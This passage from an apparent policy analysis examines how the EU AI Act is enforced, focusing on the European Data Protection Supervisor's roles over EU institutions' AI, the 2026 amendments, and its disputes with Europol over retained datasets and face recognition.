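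Malta is one of the countries that moved partway towards Wiewiórowski's model. Its data protection commissioner, Ian Deguara, said in the IDPC's *Interview with MLex* (2025) that his office would supervise certain high-risk systems. Spain created a dedicated AI agency. Italy's Law 132 of September 2025 gave market surveillance to the national cybersecurity agency, which answers to the prime minister, and the German government chose the Federal Network Agency in its bill of February 2026. The joint opinion was meant to rule out choices like Italy's, because a government may not want its own agency to find fault with its AI.

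Wiewiórowski (2026), in *Governance and Enforcement structure of the AI Act*, told members of the European Parliament that many early commentators had read his appointment as AI supervisor of the EU institutions as a hint that national governments should choose their data protection authorities for the same role. He said several member states did so, but others chose differently, mainly because of the scope of the market to be supervised. He stressed that data protection authorities keep all their GDPR powers over AI that processes personal data, even when a system is not high-risk and another body enforces the AI Act.

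This is close to the overlap that his office feared in 2020, and much now depends on how well the authorities cooperate. The EDPB and the Commission have agreed to write joint guidelines on how the two laws fit together. The EDPB has no role in enforcing the AI Act.

### Compensation and the Council of Europe convention

Wiewiórowski's office made similar demands in Opinion 42/2023, from October 2023, on two proposed liability directives. One updated the rules on defective products to cover software. The other would have helped people who sue over harm from AI, by letting courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that the defendant's fault had caused the system's harmful output. The office wanted both the disclosure and the presumption to be available whatever the system's risk category. It also wanted equivalent protection for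 people harmed by AI used by EU institutions.

Lawmakers adopted the product directive in 2024, and it covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. The Commission withdrew the other proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. The product directive compensates for injury, damaged property and lost data, but not for a missed job. The rejected applicant would therefore have to rely on the GDPR, discrimination law or her country's ordinary liability rules, usually without knowing how the system had ranked her.

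The second text was the Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation with members well beyond the EU. Wiewiórowski told Communications Daily that the Council could produce binding global rules, which the G7 and the OECD do not. In Opinion 20/2022, his office had asked the EU to negotiate for strong safeguards for affected people and for supervisors with real powers to investigate and enforce. By March 2024 the office was disappointed with the draft, which it called too general and largely declaratory.

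The Council of Europe adopted the convention in May 2024, and the EU signed it that September. It requires accessible remedies, a way to complain and independent oversight. However, each country can decide whether to apply its obligations directly to private companies or deal with those companies by other means, and it does not cover national security activities. It gives people in the EU little that they could use in a complaint beyond what the AI Act already provides.

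### The 2026 changes to the AI Act

The Digital Omnibus on AI reopened several of these questions. *EDPB and EDPS Warn Against Weakening AI Act Safeguards* (Pingen, 2026) reported that the two bodies adopted Joint Opinion 1/2026 on 20 January 2026, supporting simpler rules but not weaker protection of fundamental rights. The lawmakers gave their answer in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Union, 2026), adopted on 8 July, which also postponed the high-risk rules, partly because member states had been slow to set up their authorities.

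The clearest success was on registration. A provider can avoid the high-risk requirements by declaring that its system, though used in a high-risk field, poses no significant risk, but it must still register the system in a public EU database. The Commission wanted to drop that duty. The EDPB and EDPS (2026) objected that this would "significantly undermine accountability" and tempt providers to claim undeserved exemptions. According to the law firm Reed Smith, they also considered the projected savings marginal. Lawmakers kept the duty but shortened the form, which no longer includes a summary of the provider's reasons. The public can still find an exempt system, but only the authorities can ask to see the assessment behind the exemption.

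The two bodies also wanted to keep the duty of AI providers and users to ensure that their staff understand AI. Lawmakers reduced this to a duty to support staff in learning about it, without guaranteeing any particular level of knowledge. Data protection authorities gained a firmer role in regulatory sandboxes, where companies test new systems under supervision. The EDPB did not get the observer seat on the AI Board that the joint opinion had requested.

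The largest change in enforcement expanded the role of the Commission's AI Office. It is now the only supervisor of AI systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, also made the underlying general-purpose model, with exceptions for areas such as policing, border control and finance. A typical case is a chatbot from a company that trains its own models. The AI Office also supervises AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. It can inspect premises, impose fines and act on complaints from the public. A national authority that suspects a violation can ask the AI Office to step in, but the AI Office has up to four months to say whether it will.

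This should make decisions about the biggest providers more consistent. It also gives the Commission far more power than the chairmanship that the EDPB and the EDPS opposed in 2021. Wiewiórowski was particularly concerned that the AI Office might encroach on his independent supervision of AI in the EU institutions. The joint opinion asked lawmakers to define the AI Office's role clearly in the law's binding articles.

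The exception for EU institutions is in recital 31 rather than in the new Article 75. A recital helps to interpret a law but creates no rule. If the Commission built a chatbot on its own general-purpose model, the wording of Article 75 alone would make the AI Office the chatbot's only supervisor, and the Commission would be supervising itself. Article 74 still names the EDPS as the market surveillance authority for EU institutions, so Wiewiórowski's office would have a strong case for taking over, but it might first have to argue this with the Commission.

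## Supervising AI used by the EU's own institutions

National authorities enforce most of the AI Act, but Wiewiórowski enforces it when an EU institution uses AI. He described this work to members of the European Parliament on 4 March 2026. His office has four roles under the Act and data protection law, and a single AI system can involve all of them.

### One system, four roles

An EU agency might want software that compares faces in recorded port footage with a database of suspected people smugglers. The AI Act allows this kind of identification from recordings but treats it as high-risk.

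The EDPS might first examine the software as a notified body. Under Article 43 of the Act, the maker of a biometric system can assess the system itself if it has fully applied recognised technical standards. Otherwise a notified body, which is an independent organisation, has to check the technical documentation and the maker's quality controls. The EDPS is the notified body for systems intended for EU institutions. Wiewiórowski told Parliament that this role also covers AI that sorts people by biometric traits or tries to recognise their emotions.

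Once the agency starts using the software, the EDPS becomes its market surveillance authority. It checks whether the system meets the Act's requirements, such as those on accuracy, record-keeping and human oversight, and can order the agency to fix the system or stop using it. A dock worker whom the system wrongly matched could complain to the EDPS, which says it has a separate form for complaints under the Act.

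As data protection authority, the office asks whether the agency should be scanning those faces at all. The scanning could be unlawful under the EUDPR even if the software met every technical requirement in the AI Act, for example because officers could find the smugglers just as well with a few photographs.

The office's fourth role is as an AI user. If Wiewiórowski's staff used an AI tool to search the office's records, the office would have to follow the Act too, and would supervise its own compliance. He said the office must "lead by example".

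Market surveillance authorities must tell the bodies that protect fundamental rights about serious incidents with high-risk AI. For the EU institutions, those bodies are the European Ombudsman, the authority that oversees European political parties, and the EDPS in its data protection role. Because the EDPS is also the market surveillance authority for these institutions, it has to share this information with itself.

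### Fines

Article 100 of the Act lets the EDPS fine an EU institution up to €1.5 million for a prohibited practice and up to €750,000 for other violations. A company that uses a prohibited practice can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Fines on EU institutions go into the general EU budget, which also funds most of those institutions, so the money largely returns to its source. The embarrassment would probably harm an institution more than the fine, and an order to switch off a system would harm it more than either.

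The office can fine institutions for little at the moment, because the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems do not apply until December 2027. The prohibitions are the most important part of the Act that it can enforce today. Article 100 also covers only the institutions, not the companies that sell them AI. This limits the office's reach, because the institutions tend not to develop their own tools and increasingly depend on products already on the market, according to remarks Wiewiórowski made in May 2026, reported by Schröter.

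### What the office has done so far

Wiewiórowski has set up a separate AI unit under Sonia Perez Romero. He moved staff there from other units and recruited others with budget help from Parliament. His office also runs a network of "AI Act correspondents", its contacts on AI inside the institutions.

With the correspondents' help, the office surveyed potentially high-risk systems and published the results. Wiewiórowski told Parliament that most of these systems were in employment or in what EU law calls freedom, security and justice, which includes policing and border control. His staff have since made study visits to Europol and Frontex. The survey is a sensible guide to where to look first, but it may well undercount, because it was voluntary and institutions judged for themselves which of their systems might be high-risk.

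The office has also launched a pilot sandbox for the institutions. The pilot is partly a test of whether the office has the staff and technology to run a full sandbox, which Wiewiórowski said he did not yet know. The Act does not oblige him to offer one, but he said the institutions were so interested that he felt he had to.

Before the prohibitions took effect in February 2025, Wiewiórowski wrote to the institutions asking them to check whether they used any banned AI, stop at once if they did, and report back. None reported any. Whatever the replies, the letter was useful because no institution can now claim that it had not heard of the rules. The replies are only limited evidence that the institutions use no banned AI, because an institution can report only the systems it knows about, may misinterpret the prohibitions, and has an obvious reason to read them narrowly. An inspection could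 test the replies, but Wiewiórowski did not mention one when he called the letter part of a "soft approach to enforcement".

### Advising and policing from one office

An office that helps an agency build a system may be reluctant to condemn it later. In a full sandbox, Article 57 also protects participants who follow the authority's guidance in good faith from fines for breaking the Act. If the EDPS gave an agency bad advice and the agency followed it in good faith, the EDPS could not fine the agency for the resulting breach.

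Certification raises a similar problem. If the EDPS approved the port software and it then matched the wrong people, any serious investigation would have to examine whether the EDPS should have approved it.

Wiewiórowski keeps the AI unit independent of his office's data protection staff, and in March 2026 he was considering new rules of procedure on how the two sides cooperate and what confidential information they may share. This should help where AI law and data protection law overlap. It helps less with certification, because he described one unit as responsible for all the office's duties under the AI Act. The people who approve a system and those who later inspect it could therefore be close colleagues, and the AI unit and the data protection staff both report to him.

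Lawmakers, not Wiewiórowski, decided to give his office both jobs, and they did the same at national level for biometric systems that police and migration authorities use. They may have wanted to keep outside assessors away from sensitive police technology. The arrangement also has a practical benefit, since someone who has read a system's documentation already knows where to look for faults.

Capacity is also a concern. The office carried out six data protection audits in 2025, one more than planned, according to Agence Europe. It supervises close to 80 bodies, so at that pace each would get an audit about once every 13 years, and any AI inspections would add to that work.

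Complaints to the EDPS rose nearly fivefold in 2025, to 2,725, of which only 133 were admissible. Admissible complaints rose by 23%, which implies about 108 in 2024. Inadmissible complaints rose from roughly 450 to 2,600, mostly because people complained about bodies that the EDPS does not supervise.

Wiewiórowski linked the increase to AI tools. This could mean that more people have grievances about AI, or that more people are using chatbots to write complaints and sending them to the wrong authority. The second explanation fits the figures better, because complaints that belonged at the EDPS grew far more slowly, but it remains unproven. Most admissible complaints were about the Commission, as in earlier years, and typically concerned people's right to see their data or to know how an institution uses it.

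### The dispute over Europol's data

The office has barely begun to use its AI Act powers, so the best evidence of what it can achieve is its data protection work, above all on Europol. National police forces send Europol large datasets, such as the contents of seized phones and servers, for analysis. Europol may normally keep data only on certain categories of people, including suspects, witnesses and victims. But a seized phone also holds messages from people who may fit none of these categories, such as the owner's dentist and children, and separating out their data takes time.

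Europol's director, Catherine De Bolle, prompted the EDPS's inquiry into these datasets in 2019. The following year the office found that the risks to people in the data were high and the effect on their rights severe. It only admonished Europol and asked for an action plan within two months, although nobody had yet prevented it from doing more. It considered an order to erase the data disproportionate because Europol was best placed to find a solution, according to *Europol unlawfully processing personal data of vast numbers of innocent people* by the civil liberties group Statewatch, which called the office's response "a slap on the wrist".

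On 3 January 2022 Wiewiórowski gave Europol six months to sort each new dataset and ordered it to delete whatever it had not sorted by then. He allowed 12 months for the data it already held because of its "operational needs", as Behr reported for the technology outlet DIGIT.

National governments considered the data crucial to their investigations, according to Agence Europe's *Retroactive data processing, European Data Protection Supervisor challenges Europol's new mandate*. They had a point, because a phone number that seems irrelevant now may turn out months later to belong to a drug courier, and police who have deleted it by then will miss the connection. But the same reasoning would justify keeping everyone's data forever, since any of it might be useful one day.

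The lawmakers agreed with the governments, and an amended Europol Regulation entered into force on 28 June 2022, about halfway through the 12 months. Two of its articles allowed member states to authorise Europol retroactively to process the large datasets they had already shared, as Wahl explained in *General Court* (2023). The order therefore lost most of its practical effect before Europol had to comply with it.

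Wiewiórowski's office sued Parliament and the Council that September, arguing that the change undermined its independence. The EU's General Court dismissed the case a year later without examining that argument, because it found that the new provisions did not directly affect the EDPS's legal situation, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The action brought by the European Data Protection Supervisor* (2023). The office appealed, and in May 2025 an Advocate General (AG), an independent adviser to the Court of Justice, supported its case, as Riehle reported in *AG*.

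The Court of Justice nevertheless ruled against the EDPS on 17 November 2026. According to Baldari (2026), in *La Corte di giustizia contro il Garante europeo dei dati*, the EDPS lost because it is not a "constitutional body" and therefore has a limited mandate. Parliament, the Council and the Commission can challenge any EU law. According to Alexandersson (2026), in *EU-dom gör EU:s dataskyddsmyndighet meningslös*, the EDPS must first show that a law directly affects its own legal position, and the Court found that the EDPS had formally lost no powers.

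On its own terms this is reasonable, because the EDPS could still issue a new order to Europol. But it leaves few parties both able and willing to bring such a case. The three institutions that can sue had proposed or passed the law, and the member states, which can also sue, had wanted to keep the data. Someone whose number is in one of the datasets will rarely know it. The Court did not decide whether the 2022 law was valid or whether keeping the data respected people's rights.

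Europol must still obey any EDPS order that lawmakers do not reverse, so Alexandersson, who writes for a Swedish digital rights foundation, goes too far when he argues in his headline that the judgment makes the EDPS meaningless. But governments now know that they can get an unwelcome order reversed and that the EDPS will probably be unable to challenge the reversal in court.

### Algorithms and face recognition at Europol

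Europol also wanted to train its own machine learning models, and the EDPS examined this while the dispute over the datasets was still going on. In a "flash inspection" in September 2021, EDPS inspectors found almost no documents on monitoring the training that dated from when Europol was developing the models, according to Computer Weekly. The documents Europol sent to the EDPS were written after development stopped and only partly reflected what its staff had done. The inspectors also noted that nobody had considered the risk of bias. Europol's analysts thought the models were unlikely to wrongly implicate anyone, but without records from the time, the inspectors had no good way to check this.

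The EDPS had more influence when Europol consulted it in advance, as Europol must before certain high-risk uses of data. In October 2023 Europol asked about replacing FACE, the face recognition system it had built in 2016, with a product from NEC. Wiewiórowski signed the EDPS's opinion on 20 December 2023.

In the new system, a member of staff first checks that an image is good enough. The software then compares the face with those stored and displays up to 50 possible matches. An analyst with some training in comparing faces picks out any likely ones, and a biometrics specialist reviews the full list without knowing the analyst's choice. If they disagree, a third person decides. Europol passes on the result as a lead, not as proof of identity.

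The office accepted these checks in its opinion but warned that, without a minimum similarity score, the software could show 50 faces even when the person was not in the database, and a tired analyst might see a resemblance in one of them. It therefore told Europol to run a six-month pilot, record how often searches produced leads and where the right face appeared in the list, and use the results to set a minimum score and perhaps shorten the list, for example to 20 faces. It also told Europol to leave out children under 12 unless it could show that the software was accurate for them.

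His office applied the necessity test to each purpose separately. Europol had justified using face recognition for analysis in particular investigations, but it had not clearly explained why it needed the technology for general cross-checking between member states' data or for deciding whether incoming data was relevant to its work. The office said it could not judge the cross-checking until Europol described it properly and assessed whether it was strictly necessary and proportionate. The office also warned that storing images from major international events too freely could amount to general surveillance.

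The 2022 law that undid Wiewiórowski's deletion order also added biometric data used for identification to the types of data that Europol may process only where "strictly necessary and proportionate", a tougher test than the one for national police. The opinion relied on this test throughout. He let the system go ahead with conditions, which is consistent with his call for a ban, since that call concerned only public spaces.

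But prior consultation also has limits, because the office can assess only what an agency tells it. For example, some of Europol's technical papers mentioned searching outside databases, but its main risk assessment did not. The office therefore left these searches out of its opinion and asked Europol to consult it again before any major change.

### Hidden systems and a new investigation

In 2026 Computer Weekly and the investigative outlets CORRECTIV and Solomon reported that Europol had for years run systems without proper security or data protection controls. The largest, the Computer Forensic Network, held about 2,000 terabytes by 2019, almost 420 times as much as Europol's official criminal databases, according to Agence Europe's *Europol accused of exploiting secret databases in breach of European privacy laws*. The data included phone records, identity documents and location data,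 some of it about people not suspected of a crime. Another tool, the Pressure Cooker, analysed information from the internet. Insiders told the reporters it might still be in use, according to CORRECTIV's *They protect the law while breaking it*.

These reports also make the 2025 letter on prohibited AI less reassuring. If staff can run a system outside their IT department's control, it may never appear on the list that the institution checks before answering the EDPS.

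Wiewiórowski's own office, the EDPS, closed its monitoring of Europol in February 2026 although the agency had still not carried out 15 important security recommendations, Agence Europe reported. Neither lawmakers nor judges had forced the EDPS to stop. In July, after the media reports, the migration campaign group Front-Lex filed a complaint asking the EDPS to ban any Europol data processing that breaks EU law, according to Computer Weekly's *Complaint urges ban on ‘unlawful’ Europol processing of personal data* (2026).

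Oren (2026) reported in *Europol Faces Renewed Scrutiny Over Data Protection Failures* on 6 November that the EDPS had since opened a fact-finding investigation into the two systems. It has not established any new violation. According to internal documents, the forensic network kept poor records of who used it, so investigators may be unable to tell who viewed or changed a file. Europol rejects the allegations and says they misrepresent how it works. It says it approached the EDPS about its systems voluntarily and is adding safeguards as it moves to a new forensic environment.

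If the office finds violations, it must first send Europol its evidence, its legal assessment and the measures it is considering, and let the agency respond (EDPS, 2023). The law may change in the meantime. In June 2026 the Commission proposed doubling Europol's staff and widening its powers over data, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU moves to turn Europol into an operational police force*. Parliament and the Council could therefore legalise what the EDPS is investigating before the EDPS reaches a decision, and after the November judgment it would have little prospect of challenging the new law in court.
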